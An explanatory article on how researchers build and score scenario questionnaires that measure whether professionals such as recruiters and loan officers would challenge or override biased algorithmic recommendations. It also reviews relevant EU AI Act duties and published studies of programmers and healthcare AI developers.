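# Scenario questionnaires on professionals' willingness to challenge or override algorithmic recommendations

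## What does willingness to override an algorithm mean, and why ask people about it?

Software now ranks job applicants, scores loan requests and sorts benefit claims, but a person often still makes or confirms the final decision. Some researchers use questionnaires to find out what these people would do if the software's recommendation looked wrong. Each questionnaire briefly describes a work situation (a scenario, or "vignette") that includes an algorithm's recommendation, and records how respondents say they would react.

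A recruiter is filling a post in accounting. The software lists twenty applicants in order of predicted fit. The recruiter sees that most of the women are in the lower half, although several have the same qualifications and years of experience as men near the top. The hiring manager wants five names by the end of the afternoon.

This recommendation is biased because it treats a group worse without justification. A ranking can also be inaccurate without being biased, for instance if the software misread dates on some CVs and pushed men and women down at random. The recruiter would have grounds to depart from either ranking. Spotting a misread date mainly takes attention, but objecting to a pattern that disadvantages women also requires a view about fairness, and perhaps a willingness to defend it to the hiring manager.

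### The acts that count as intervening

Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, divide human oversight of an AI system into monitoring it and intervening. Under intervening they list correcting an output, halting a process, flagging a case, escalating a decision, and retraining or redesigning the system. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) adds changing the system's inputs and passing the intervention on to somebody else. Much of this is out of a recruiter's reach. Here is what remains, together with the noticing that has to come first:

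| Act | What the recruiter does | What happens to this shortlist |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing a problem | Sees that equally qualified women rank lower | Nothing yet |
| Asking for reasons | Asks the vendor or an in-house analyst what drives the scores | Nothing, unless the answer prompts a further step |
| Seeking a second opinion | Shows the ranking to a colleague before sending it on | It may change |
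| Deciding otherwise | Moves some of the women up and sends five different names | It changes |
| Reporting the system | Tells a manager, the vendor or a regulator | Nothing today, though later shortlists may improve |
| Refusing to use it | Sets the ranking aside and reads the applications | The recruiter draws it up from scratch |

Professionals can challenge an algorithm's recommendation by asking for reasons, seeking a review or reporting it, whether or not the decision changes. Overriding it means making a final decision that differs from it. Refusing to use the recommendation doesn't fit neatly into either category, because a recruiter who ignores an algorithm's ranking may still choose the same candidates.

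People can be willing to do one of these acts and unwilling to do another. One recruiter might reorder the list without telling anyone, which helps the women on it but leaves the next recruiter with the same faulty software. Another might complain to the vendor but forward the list unchanged. A questionnaire that asks only "would you change the ranking?" would record the second recruiter as passive, so each act needs its own question. Noticing bias is harder to measure, because a scenario that describes the bias can't show whether the respondent would have noticed it unaided.

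These categories are even less distinct in real jobs. At Jobindex, the Danish job portal described in *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026), recruiters are ultimately responsible for which candidates the firm contacts, and they supplement the software's recommendations with manual searches. If the software recommended mostly men, a recruiter could search for more women without rejecting any of the recommendations.

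### Willingness as a stated intention

The theory of planned behaviour is the usual starting point for linking people's intentions to their actions. Ajzen (1991), in *Theory of planned behavior*, treats an intention as an indication of how hard someone is willing to try, and says three things shape it. The first is attitude, a person's own evaluation of the act, such as whether the recruiter sees reordering the list as fairer or as a waste of time. The second is the subjective norm, the social pressure the person perceives, here from the hiring manager and colleagues. The third is perceived behavioural control, or how easy or difficult the act seems. A recruiter who doubts that the software or the job description allows reordering has little perceived control. The intention should be stronger when all three are more favourable, but their relative weight varies with the behaviour and the situation,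 and in some applications only attitude has a significant effect.

In the theory, perceived control influences the intention and also helps to predict the action directly. If two people are equally set on learning to ski, Ajzen expects the more confident one to persevere longer. Actual control matters too, because people can act on an intention only if they are free to do so.

A Polish case shows how working conditions and managers can limit that freedom. The European Data Protection Supervisor, the privacy watchdog for the EU's own institutions, describes it in TechDispatch's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). Between 2014 and 2019, Poland's employment services used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three categories, which determined how much support each received. Advisers had the authority to override the category, but they had heavy workloads, little training and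 no clear guidance on when to do so, and some local managers discouraged or forbade overrides. An adviser could have firmly intended to correct bad classifications and still had almost no opportunity to do so.

The theory also implies that a question should specify the behavior it is meant to predict. In Ajzen's example, researchers who want to predict whether people will donate money to the Red Cross must ask about that act, not about donating in general or helping the Red Cross. By that standard, "I would stand up to an unfair algorithm" is a poor item. "I would move the equally qualified women up before sending this list" is much better because it specifies the action and the setting.

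The National Cancer Institute's guide to measuring health behaviour distinguishes willingness, which is an openness to acting in certain circumstances, from intention, which is a plan, and expectation, which is a prediction about oneself. The recruiter might plan to correct biased rankings but still expect to let this one through because the manager is waiting. Researchers who measure willingness in the institute's sense describe a situation and offer a graded series of responses, a format close to that of a scenario questionnaire. In practice, studies often mix these concepts. Armitage and Conner's 2001 review, which the institute cites, covered 154 studies of planned behaviour, of which 20 used pure intention measures, 40 measured expectations and 88 combined them. The safest term for what a scenario questionnaire collects is "stated intention", meaning what respondents say they would do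 in the situation described, which may differ from what they go on to do.

### Trust, aversion, courage and speaking up

Trust is a belief about the system, and it is a poor proxy for willingness to override, because people can distrust advice and follow it anyway. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* discusses work by Lacroux and Martin-Lacroux, who found that recruiters trusted recommendations from human experts more than recommendations from AI. That finding doesn't show that recruiters would reject the AI's advice more often. Barot (2024), in *Believing or doubting*, an article for the French data-protection authority's research lab, describes a 2021 experiment by Gaube and others in which doctors received diagnostic advice labelled as coming from either an algorithm or a human, though humans had written all of it. The more expert doctors rated the advice lower when the label named an AI, but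 the quality of their diagnoses still depended on the quality of the advice, whatever the label.

Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject algorithmic advice even when it is better than one's own judgment. Dietvorst and colleagues showed it in 2015 with forecasting tasks such as predicting how well MBA students would do. Participants who had seen the algorithm make mistakes tended to choose human forecasts, even though these contained up to twice as much error, according to Barot's review. The opposite tendency, accepting a machine's output without enough checking, is called automation bias. In a 2021 experiment by Jacobs and colleagues, which Barot also reviews, clinicians chose treatments for fictitious psychiatric patients. When the software recommended the wrong treatment, clinicians who saw its advice did worse than those who had none.

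A respondent who dislikes algorithms on principle will say they would override the recommendation in every scenario, and will score high without showing any sensitivity to bias. An employer or regulator presumably wants warranted override, meaning departure from recommendations that were in fact wrong or biased. A questionnaire can distinguish warranted override from aversion only if some of its scenarios contain a sound recommendation.

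Moral courage means acting on principle at some personal risk, so how far it overlaps with willingness to override depends on how risky overriding is for the person doing it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) includes among its oversight principles that overseers should know they may override and that doing so should not harm their careers, even where the employer measures throughput. Where both conditions hold, correcting a ranking takes little courage. Elsewhere it can take a good deal. According to TechDispatch, operators may let an output stand because they fear the consequences if they override it and the system later turns out to have been right.

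Speaking up at work means telling someone who can act, which is different from overriding an algorithm. A recruiter who silently reorders an algorithm's list has overridden it without speaking up. *Who Speaks for Ethics?* (2025) surveyed software practitioners, and 123 of 217 respondents reported that their organisation's software raised ethical concerns to some extent. Of the 181 who answered a further question, 68 had been asked to contribute to software they considered unethical. Developers in that position can object or refuse, but they have no algorithmic recommendation to override.

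### Why regulators and employers care

EU law requires high-risk AI systems to allow human override. Under the AI Act, as reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, providers must supply these systems in a form that lets human overseers detect anomalies, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, and stop the system. Overseers must also be able to decide not to use the system, or to "disregard, override or reverse" its output. The European Commission's *Article 26* page lists the duties of deployers, the organisations that use these systems. Deployers must give oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. If they have reason to think that a system presents a risk as the Act defines it, they must inform the provider or distributor and the market surveillance authority, and suspend its use.

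These duties do not apply yet. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation postponed them. That regulation has been in force since 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Cobalt's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The final text from the Council of the EU (2026) sets new dates of 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include recruitment and credit scoring, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products under the safety laws listed in Annex I. High-risk systems already on the market before the relevant date generally come under the rules only if their design changes significantly afterwards. If such systems are intended for public authorities, their providers and deployers must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design has not changed.

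The two articles secure overseers' ability and authority, but nothing in them makes overseers want to use either. Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi (2025), in *Better together?*, read the Act as placing people in oversight roles to counteract unfair AI. They concede that this may be a high expectation, and criticise the lack of provisions on how organisations should arrange the oversight. TechDispatch lists the belief that operators will have "fitting intentions" among the flawed assumptions behind human oversight. Questionnaires about willingness are an attempt to check that assumption.

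Employers have a reason to check this willingness before 2027. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a credit score from the German company SCHUFA counted as a fully automated decision, although bank employees formally decided on each loan. According to Barot, the employees' involvement was not meaningful because they systematically relied on the score and never contested it. A firm whose recruiters always accept the ranking could face a similar argument.

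### Why researchers ask instead of watching

Counting overrides at work is the obvious alternative to a questionnaire, but outsiders can rarely do this because employers hold the records. Article 26 of the EU AI Act requires deployers to keep the automatically generated logs they control for at least six months, but does not generally require them to publish those logs. It also doesn't specify whether the logs must show an override or the reason for it. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026), which turns Article 14 into a checklist for recruiters' software, includes a separate question on how the organisation logs and traces overrides.

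Interpreting override records is harder than getting access to them. If a firm's recruiters override 5% of rankings, they may be complacent, or the software may be good. Telling which requires knowing which rankings were biased, and that is seldom known for real recommendations. Often nobody could tell by looking at one case. Gaube and colleagues give group fairness as an example of something overseers monitor across many decisions. A log might show that a recruiter moved a woman from twelfth place to fourth, but not whether twelfth place was unfair.

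The writer of a scenario can stipulate that the women's qualifications are equal, then change one detail at a time, such as the deadline or the manager's attitude, and put the same case to hundreds of people. Experimenters can also plant a biased recommendation in a task and record the decisions, as some have done with human-resources and banking professionals, but that takes more effort per participant. A questionnaire takes less because respondents give up nothing by choosing the admirable answer, which is also the main reason to be wary of it.

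### Correlation, standard deviation and d

Studies in this area often report the standard deviation, which measures how widely scores spread around their average. If recruiters' scores on a seven-point willingness scale follow a bell curve with an average of 4 and a standard deviation of 1, about two thirds of the scores lie between 3 and 5.

A correlation, written r, describes how closely two measures rise and fall together. It ranges from −1 (one falls exactly as the other rises) through 0 (no straight-line relation) to 1 (they rise together exactly). Squaring r gives the share of the variation in one measure that a straight-line relation with the other accounts for, so an r of 0.5 corresponds to 25%. Correlation reflects people's relative positions and ignores the overall level. If every recruiter promised exactly two more overrides than they later made, the promised and actual numbers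 would correlate perfectly even though every promise was too high.

The effect size d expresses the difference between two groups in units of standard deviation:

d = (mean of group A − mean of group B) / standard deviation within the groups

If recruiters with bias training average 4.5 and those without it average 4, again with a standard deviation of 1, then d is 0.5. By a common rule of thumb, 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. Even with a medium effect, the groups overlap heavily. If scores follow a bell curve, about 31% of the trained recruiters would score below the untrained average.

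## How is a scenario questionnaire about overriding an algorithm built and scored?

Researchers build and score a scenario questionnaire in six steps. They define what counts as an override, write the scenarios, ask experts what the right response is, choose a response format, run a pilot and score the answers. To illustrate each step, this section uses a questionnaire for loan officers at a bank whose software recommends approving or refusing each application. All the wording and numbers in the example are invented.

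### Defining the act and writing the scenario

The loan questionnaire has separate items for overriding (approving a loan that the software recommended refusing) and for challenging (asking the software team to justify a score, or reporting a concern to the compliance department). The officers read a scenario like this, with one of the two italic phrases at each point:

> You have the authority to approve or refuse loans. An applicant asks for *€3,000 / €30,000*. This morning, the software recommended approving a loan of the same amount for someone with the same income, debts and repayment record. It recommends refusing hers. Its explanation shows that *her nationality / her postcode, in a district where most residents are immigrants,* lowered her score. The bank's analysts have found that this information does not improve predictions of repayment. To approve the loan, you would have to *tick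 a box / write a two-page report and defend it to your manager*.

The italic phrases vary the stakes, the type of bias and the downside of overriding. Each feature has two levels, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 versions. All eight contain a biased recommendation, but a usable questionnaire would also include sound ones.

Most of the remaining text establishes that the recommendation is biased. Without the analysts' finding, an officer could reasonably assume that people in some districts default more often. Respondents fill gaps like this with their own expectations, and may do so differently in different versions. An officer who reads "€30,000" might picture a wealthier applicant than one who reads "€3,000", and the researchers would then be varying wealth along with the stakes.

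Treischl and Wolbring reviewed 441 publications that used scenarios with varied features. Their review, which appeared in *Vignette Analysis* (2022), a journal issue edited by Verneuer-Emre, Eifler and Dülmer, describes two remedies for this problem that Dafoe and colleagues tested in 2018. Spelling out the background details helped somewhat, but telling respondents that chance had determined the varied feature worked better. In a loan questionnaire, researchers could tell respondents that the bank is trying out two override procedures and has assigned branches to them by lottery, but they couldn't plausibly claim that chance had determined the applicant's nationality.

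In *Best Practice Recommendations for Designing and Implementing Experimental Vignette Methodology Studies*, Aguinis and Bradley (2014) advise researchers to use situations that respondents know and to take the levels of each feature from real settings. They suggest asking people similar to the intended respondents what is realistic. Loan officers, for example, might say that nobody at their bank approves a €30,000 loan by ticking a box. Treischl and Wolbring warn that respondents who see implausible combinations of features may stop paying attention or taking the survey seriously.

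If deleting the implausible versions meant that large loans always came with a report and small ones with a tick box, nobody could tell whether the officers were reacting to the amount or to the paperwork. Auspurg, Hinz and Liebig point out in *Complexity, Learning Effects and Plausibility of Vignettes in the Factorial Survey Design* that a main reason to vary the features is to separate influences that usually occur together. It would be better to replace €30,000 with an amount for which both procedures are believable.

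Aguinis and Bradley also recommend more immersive formats such as video, which fewer than 6% of the studies they reviewed had used. These formats may add little for loan officers, who already read applications on a screen. In a study of fear of crime in *Vignette Analysis*, Eifler and Petzold found that using photographs instead of written descriptions made a difference only for features of the setting, such as darkness. A written scenario does lack the pressure of the job, and Aguinis and Bradley accept that hypothetical scenarios may not reproduce such pressures.

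### Asking experts for the right response

Someone must establish whether the recommendation in each scenario should be overridden. In *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses (2026) used ChatGPT to draft 42 fictional cases from a medical textbook, with deliberately wrong recommendations for about half of them. They checked the reference diagnoses against the textbook, and a physician then reviewed the cases and finalised the diagnoses.

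Bias is harder to settle this way because it has no equivalent of the textbook diagnosis. Experts on lending might agree that the nationality version is discriminatory but disagree about the postcode version. They might also agree that both are biased but disagree about whether the officer should approve the loan at once or refer it to someone senior. Researchers need several experts working independently to find such disagreements, and can then rewrite the versions on which the experts disagree.

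Situational judgement tests, which employers and universities use to select people, require more work from experts. These tests describe a problem at work and usually offer several possible responses, which experts have written and rated. In *The Validity of Single-Response Situational Judgment Tests*, Martín-Raugh, Gallegos and colleagues examine a cheaper variant in which respondents evaluate a single incident, so experts need not write or rate several options. A loan officer might read that a colleague approved the loan without telling anyone about the postcode, and rate how good a response that was. The rating would show what the officer thinks of a colleague's conduct, which may differ from what the officer would do.

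### Response formats

The same scenario can lead to quite different questions:

| Format | Item for the loan officers | Answer that shows more willingness to override |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement | "I would approve this loan", from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree) | A higher number |
| Likelihood | "How likely is it, from 0 to 100%, that you would approve this loan?" | A higher percentage |
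| Graded actions | Choose one: refuse the loan, ask for a justification, refer the case to a manager, approve the loan | An action further along the list |
| Required confidence | "How confident, from 1 to 100%, would you need to be in your own assessment to disregard the software?" | A lower percentage |

Agreement items are easy to answer, but small changes of wording matter. "I would approve this loan" states an intention, but an officer could agree with "I would like to approve this loan" as a wish while fully expecting to refuse it. Likelihood items are closer to predictions of one's own behavior. Choudhury and colleagues asked clinicians how likely they were to act on each recommendation, using a seven-point scale instead of percentages.

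Percentages allow finer distinctions, but an officer who answers 70 may not mean anything different from one who answers 65. Some researchers let respondents choose their own numbers. In *Designing Multi-Factorial Survey Experiments*, Sauer, Auspurg and Hinz (2020) compared this open scale with an eleven-point scale by asking 408 students to judge whether fictional employees' earnings were fair. The open scale produced more measurement problems, including missing answers, and they recommend the ordinary rating scale. The drawback of a rating scale is that an officer who has given one applicant the top score of 7 can't register a stronger intention for the next.

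Asking respondents to choose among graded actions forces them to commit to one, but researchers must also rank the actions. Scoring the four options from 0 to 3 would treat approving the loan as a stronger form of referring it to a manager, although these are different kinds of action.

*Alignment Between Cardiologists and AI-Driven Diagnostic Systems* (Mahdavi, White and colleagues, 2026) used the required-confidence format with heart specialists. The answer gives the threshold of confidence a person would need to override the software, so predicting an override also requires knowing how confident the person is. An officer with a threshold of 70% who is 60% sure would follow the software. The format fits diagnosis better than bias, because an officer may be unsure whether the applicant will repay but certain that her nationality should not count against her.

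### "What would you do?" and "What should one do?"

A "would" question asks what the officer would do, and a "should" question asks what the right response is. The answers can differ, since an officer may know that the loan should be approved and still expect to refuse it because the report would take all afternoon. *German medical students' views regarding artificial intelligence in medicine* asked a "should" question about whose judgement should prevail if a physician and a well-tested, accurate algorithm disagree about treatment. Of 833 students, 687 (82.5%) agreed that it should be the physician's. This result doesn't show how many of them would override an algorithm themselves.

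*The Effects of Response Instructions on Situational Judgment Test Performance and Validity* reports an experiment in which 2,184 candidates for medical college took a situational judgement test. Researchers randomly assigned them to "would" or "should" instructions and kept the test content the same. Contrary to earlier research in low-stakes settings, they found no meaningful difference between the two wordings. This is probably because candidates who want a place answer "what would you do?" with what they think they should do.

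This matters for questionnaires about algorithms because the same items could appear in an anonymous research survey or an employer's check on its staff. When an employer is asking, "would" answers may mostly show that staff know the approved response. Whetzel and McCloy, who work on staff selection and assessment at the research organisation HumRRO, advise that "should" instructions appear to limit faking better when the stakes are high. This is reasonable for selection tests, since knowing the right response is useful in a recruit, but "should" answers don't measure whether professionals are willing to override an algorithm.

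Researchers could ask both what an officer should do and what the respondent would do. An officer who gives 7 for "an officer should approve this loan" and 4 for "I would approve this loan" reports a gap, and researchers could then ask what causes it. Equal answers are harder to interpret, because the officer may be someone who would follow through or someone who chose the more admirable answer both times.

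### Piloting the questionnaire and scoring one person

A pilot shows whether people understand the scenario as its writers intended. Choudhury and colleagues treated their first 20 participants as a pilot, found no technical or comprehension problems, and kept those answers in the final sample. Pilot participants for the loan questionnaire should also explain in their own words what, if anything, is wrong with the recommendation. If many describe it as caution about a large loan, the text has failed to convey the bias. The researchers should also check the spread of answers, because an item to which almost everyone answers 7 can't distinguish one officer from another.

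Suppose an officer reads the version with the €3,000 loan, the postcode and the two-page report, and answers four agreement items:

| Item | Act | Answer (1–7) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| I would ask the software team to justify this score | Challenge | 6 | 6 |
| I would report this use of the postcode to compliance | Challenge | 5 | 5 |
| I would approve the loan | Override | 4 | 4 |
| I would let the recommendation stand | Override, reversed | 5 | 8 − 5 = 3 |

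Agreeing with the last item means declining to override, so the researchers subtract the answer from 8, which turns a 7 into a 1. The officer's challenge score is (6 + 5) / 2 = 5.5, and the override score is (4 + 3) / 2 = 3.5. Averaging all four items gives 4.5. A colleague who scored 3.5 for challenging and 5.5 for overriding would also get 4.5. The officer would probably complain but refuse the loan, while the colleague would probably approve it and say little. The combined score doesn't show this difference, which is the one that matters most to the applicant.

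Scoring also needs a rule for missing answers. Choudhury and colleagues recorded whether clinicians accepted or rejected each recommendation, with a limit of 45 seconds per case in one of the two series of cases. Of the 1,428 decisions, 50 were unrecorded, and they counted these as rejections. In a questionnaire about overriding, that rule would count a slow or distracted respondent's missing answers as resistance to the software. It would be safer to leave such answers out or report them separately.

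Scoring methods from selection tests do not always transfer to these questionnaires. Whetzel and McCloy suggest reducing the effect of coaching by standardising each person's answers, which means subtracting the person's average from each answer and dividing by the spread of their answers. Doing this to willingness scores across several scenarios would give every officer the same average, erasing any difference in their overall willingness.

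### Fixed scales and factorial surveys

In a fixed scale, everyone answers the same items about the same scenario or scenarios. Because the questions don't vary, differences in scores come from the people (or from chance), so a bank could use the scale to compare branches or to test officers before and after training. But if every officer reads only the €3,000 postcode version with the report, a low average may mean that they care little about small loans, see nothing wrong with postcodes or dislike writing reports.

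A factorial survey can separate these explanations because researchers vary the features independently and assign the versions at random. With only eight versions, each officer can also read all of them, in random order. Here are one officer's override scores:

| Loan and type of bias | Tick a box | Two-page report | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| €3,000, nationality | 6.0 | 4.5 | −1.5 |
| €3,000, postcode | 5.0 | 3.5 | −1.5 |
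| €30,000, nationality | 6.5 | 5.5 | −1.0 |
| €30,000, postcode | 5.5 | 4.5 | −1.0 |
| Average | 5.75 | 4.5 | −1.25 |

The effect of cost is the average with the report minus the average with the tick box:

4.5 − 5.75 = −1.25

The report therefore lowers this officer's stated willingness by 1.25 points. The comparison is fair because both columns of the table contain the same mix of amounts and types of bias. The report lowers willingness less when the loan is large (−1.0) than when it is small (−1.5). This is an interaction, meaning that the effect of one feature depends on the level of another.

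With many officers, researchers estimate all the effects at once:

score = b₀ + b₁ × large loan + b₂ × postcode + b₃ × report + officer's own level + error

Each feature is coded 1 when present and 0 when absent, so b₃ is the average effect of the report. "Officer's own level" allows some officers to be more willing than others in every version. Eight answers from one officer are less informative than one answer from each of eight officers, and a model that ignores this can make the estimates look more precise than they are. Treischl and Wolbring found that, among articles with several ratings per person, 46% of those published from 2000 to 2004 ignored the problem, compared with 5% of those published from 2015 to 2018.

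Factorial surveys are less convenient for comparing people. The officer in the table would have averaged 5.75 with only the four tick-box versions and 4.5 with only the report versions. Two equally willing officers could therefore get different scores because they read different versions. Anyone who wants to rank individuals should give them all the same versions or adjust for how demanding each version is.

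Reading several versions also has a disadvantage, because an officer who sees the same refusal first with a nationality and then with a postcode will soon guess what the study is about. Aguinis and Bradley still discourage giving each person a single scenario, because respondents then have nothing to compare it with. Their reasoning is sound for most judgements, but when one answer is plainly more admirable, a single scenario may make the study's purpose harder to guess. A study could test whether this matters by giving some officers one version and others all eight.

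### How many features and scenarios

The number of possible versions grows quickly with each added feature. Seven features with four levels each produce 4⁷ = 16,384 versions. Sauer, Auspurg and Hinz chose eight features for their study of earnings, which gave 48,000 possible combinations. They used 240 of these, in twelve sets of 20, and left out implausible employees such as doctors without a university degree.

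Current studies about AI use the same techniques on a smaller scale. *AI-Induced Social Erosion* (2026), which examines whether using language models at work makes people less likely to ask colleagues for help, has 36 scenarios, and each participant rated ten of them. *What Influences Readers' and Writers' Perceived Necessity of AI Disclosure?* (2026) varies four features with two levels each and uses eight of the 16 possible combinations.

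Using only half of the combinations saves effort but loses some information. If the bank's researchers added a deadline as a fourth feature and used a standard half of the 16 versions, they could still estimate the effect of each feature, as long as interactions among three features were negligible. But they could not tell whether the report deters officers less when the loan is large or whether the deadline matters more for one type of bias, because both patterns would produce the same differences among the eight versions used.

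The usual advice on how many features and scenarios to include is hard to follow in full. Treischl and Wolbring suggest about seven features as a rough rule for avoiding both boredom and overload. For studies that infer how people weigh each feature, Aguinis and Bradley recommend at least five scenarios per feature, plus four or five repeated ones to check consistency. Seven features would require 35 scenarios before any repeats, while the average in the review was nine per person. *The Application of Factorial Surveys in General Population Samples*, by Sauer, Auspurg and colleagues, describes factorial surveys as demanding because respondents must consider several features in several scenarios. For busy professionals, three or four features seem more realistic than seven. Even the loan questionnaire, with three features, would need 15 scenarios under the five-per-feature rule, so it would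 have to reuse its eight versions with new incidental details, such as the purpose of the loan.

### A published 2 × 2 × 2 study

*When algorithms and human experts contradict, whom do users follow?* (Pal, Chua and Banerjee, 2025) used a design that looks like the loan questionnaire's. Its 804 participants were adults with an interest or some experience in stock-market investing, not finance professionals. Each imagined making an important investment decision on a website that showed two recommendations side by side. Half saw an algorithm recommend buying a stock and human analysts recommend selling it, and the other half saw the reverse. Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, three items about following each source, such as "I would like to follow the call based on algorithmic recommendation".

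Pal and colleagues measured three factors, which were participants' attitude to algorithms, their attitude to human experts and their willingness to take risks, and split the sample into a low and a high group on each. They call the study a quasi-experiment because researchers cannot randomly assign these traits. Sauer, Auspurg and Hinz also used a 2 × 2 × 2 design, but they randomly assigned students to text or tables, to an answer scale and to an order of scenarios. Differences between their groups can therefore be attributed to the format, while differences between Pal and colleagues' groups may come from other characteristics of the participants.

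Participants who viewed algorithms favourably averaged 4.71 on intention to follow the algorithm, against 2.98 for those who didn't. The gap is about 1.3 within-group standard deviations (d ≈ 1.3), which is very large. Part of it may reflect similar wording in the attitude and intention items, since one attitude item called using algorithmic recommendations for investment decisions "a good idea". Participants also stated their intentions before reporting their attitudes, which could have influenced the attitudes they reported. People who liked algorithms also tended to feel more capable as investors (r = 0.50). The researchers adjusted for this and for age, gender and education, but could not adjust for traits they hadn't measured.

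In the study, intention to follow the algorithm and intention to follow the analysts correlated positively, at 0.37, although one source said buy and the other said sell. Participants who were willing to take risks scored higher on both, and Pal and colleagues conclude that such people are inclined to follow investment advice whatever its source. Some participants may also simply agree with most statements. If a questionnaire had only "I would override" items, these participants would score high whether or not they were willing to override. The loan questionnaire's reversed item reduces this problem somewhat. An officer who answers 7 to both "I would approve the loan" and "I would let the recommendation stand" gets an override score of (7 + 1) / 2 = 4, the middle of the scale.

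## Which questionnaires exist, and what have professionals answered?

Nobody appears to have published a widely validated questionnaire that measures professionals' willingness to challenge or override algorithmic recommendations. Researchers write their own items or adapt items from scales built for other purposes, so scores from different studies can't be compared directly.

In *How to Measure Cognitive Engagement in Machine-Assisted Decision-Making?* (2025), Fischer and Schraffenberger looked for a related measure, a scale of how actively people think when software helps them decide, and ran into the same gap. They found only one closely relevant instrument, the AI Workflow Reflective Thinking Questionnaire. Its 14 items include "I checked the AI suggestions for errors" and "I considered the possibility that the AI suggestion could be wrong". Its developers wrote it to evaluate their own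 prototype, and it had not been validated. It also asks people about suggestions they have already dealt with, not about a hypothetical situation. Fischer and Schraffenberger drafted new items, mostly about whether the software helped the user compare options or evaluate a recommendation, but left testing them to future work.

The closest instruments come from studies of people who build AI systems and doctors who use them.

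### Programmers' intention to correct bias

*'It wasn't me'* (Román Almánzar, Grüning and Edinger-Schons, 2024) tested whether telling programmers that bias is their responsibility makes them more willing to correct it. The participants were 263 programmers living in the United States, recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. Three quarters were men. The article is about AI programmers, but the recruitment filter only required participants to be computer programmers.

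Each participant read one of two short texts, assigned at random, about what "leading experts" in AI supposedly agree on. In one, the experts consider a programmer's main role to be technical. They leave fairness to specialised teams, governments and company leaders, and expect that fully autonomous systems will eventually be responsible for their own decisions. In the other, the experts consider the role both technical and ethical. They count programmers among those responsible for fairness, and say an autonomous system can't be responsible because humans design it.

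Participants then rated nine statements about their intentions from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). One was "I will take corrective action to prevent further harm to marginalized groups", and another was about speaking up for minorities who face discrimination. Answers to the nine items correlated so strongly (Cronbach's alpha of 0.98, out of a maximum of 1) that some items may be near-duplicates.

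Four further items measured how far participants accept inequality between social groups, for example "It is unjust to try to make groups equal". Román Almánzar and colleagues split the sample at the median of these answers. The average intention scores were:

| Participants | Read that programmers are not responsible | Read that programmers share responsibility | Effect size (d) |
|---|---|---|---|
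| Everyone | 4.72 | 5.36 | 0.39 |
| More accepting of hierarchy | 3.71 | 5.02 | 0.79 |
| Less accepting of hierarchy | 5.61 | 5.70 | 0.05 |

Which text people read made a large difference in the half of the sample that was more accepting of hierarchy and almost none in the other half. Even after reading that they shared responsibility, the first group averaged lower than the other group did after reading the opposite.

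The median hierarchy score was 2.5 on a seven-point scale, so someone who averaged 3 mostly rejected hierarchy but still counted as "more accepting" of it. The effect appeared among people who were less committed to equality than the typical participant, and only some of them favoured hierarchy outright. Scores in the more egalitarian half also had less room to rise, since they averaged above 5.6 whichever text participants read. Everyone answered the hierarchy items after reading a text, so the text may have influenced those answers too.

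A more serious problem is that no group read neither text, so the results can't show whether one text raised intentions or the other lowered them. Román Almánzar and colleagues recommend that companies foster a sense of social responsibility among programmers, but the averages would be the same if appeals to responsibility had no effect and the text excusing programmers lowered their intentions. An employer would want to know which text had the effect before choosing between a training course and a rule against telling programmers that "fairness is somebody else's job."

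Some of the difference may also come from the wording of the texts. The version about shared responsibility includes the words "cause further harm to marginalized groups", and one of the intention items uses almost the same phrase. A participant who has just read that leading experts expect this of programmers can easily see which answer the researchers would welcome. In a check of whether the texts had changed participants' sense of responsibility, the averages did differ (5.57 and 4.80, d = 0.50), but the wording may also have influenced answers to items such as "I feel a personal responsibility for reducing unfair bias in AI".

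The texts also changed a belief that the theory of planned behaviour would treat as important. Participants who read about shared responsibility rated programmers' ability to correct bias higher (5.18, against 4.66). When Román Almánzar and colleagues included both responsibility and this rating in one analysis, only responsibility predicted intention. Perceived control may still matter, because the question was about programmers in general. A participant could believe that programmers can correct bias and still doubt that their own manager would allow it.

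Participants rated the severity of AI bias against marginalised groups at 3.95 out of 7, just below the midpoint, while their intention to correct it averaged 5.01. The two scales have different labels, so the numbers aren't strictly comparable, but they suggest that many programmers will promise to correct a problem they consider only moderate, at least when the promise has no consequences for them.

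Román Almánzar and colleagues call their texts vignettes, but these describe a debate about responsibility and give respondents no situation to react to. The two intention items described above don't specify a system, output, deadline or manager. "Corrective action" could mean retraining a model, delaying a release or mentioning the problem in a meeting, and a programmer can agree with the item without having any of these in mind. The instrument is therefore an intention scale preceded by a persuasive text, not a scenario questionnaire in the strict sense. It covers challenging only in the general form of speaking up, and it doesn't cover overriding because it includes no recommendation to override. Román Almánzar and colleagues also write that programmers with a stronger sense of social responsibility actively keep bias out of their products, although the study collected only survey answers.

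### Developers whose product works badly for a minority

Tovmasyan, Weinstein and Mittelstadt (2025), in *Values tensions and values tradeoffs in the development of healthcare artificial intelligence*, did use scenarios. Their 185 participants develop AI for healthcare. They were 28 years old on average and had spent a little over two years in a developer role. In the scenario printed in the article, a customer has found that the developer's algorithm performs worse on part of the local population, such as an ethnic minority. Participants rated from 0 to 100 how likely they were to spend the next month on each of these actions:

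- making other customers aware of the problem, in case their populations are affected too
- pausing the software and looking for evidence of how it performs on local populations
- designing a marketing strategy that highlights the product's strengths

The actions represent transparency, fairness and profit. A radiology professional wrote the scenarios, and 13 professionals in the field then said which value each action expressed. Choosing between these actions is much closer to a real decision than promising "corrective action", because the problem, time frame and alternatives are specific.

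The wording isn't neutral, though. The option to pause the software includes a reason for doing so, that it is important for finding out whether the product "produces fair results", while the marketing option includes no reason. A developer can also rate all three options 100, although in practice a small team that spends a month investigating its algorithm may have nobody left to run a marketing campaign.

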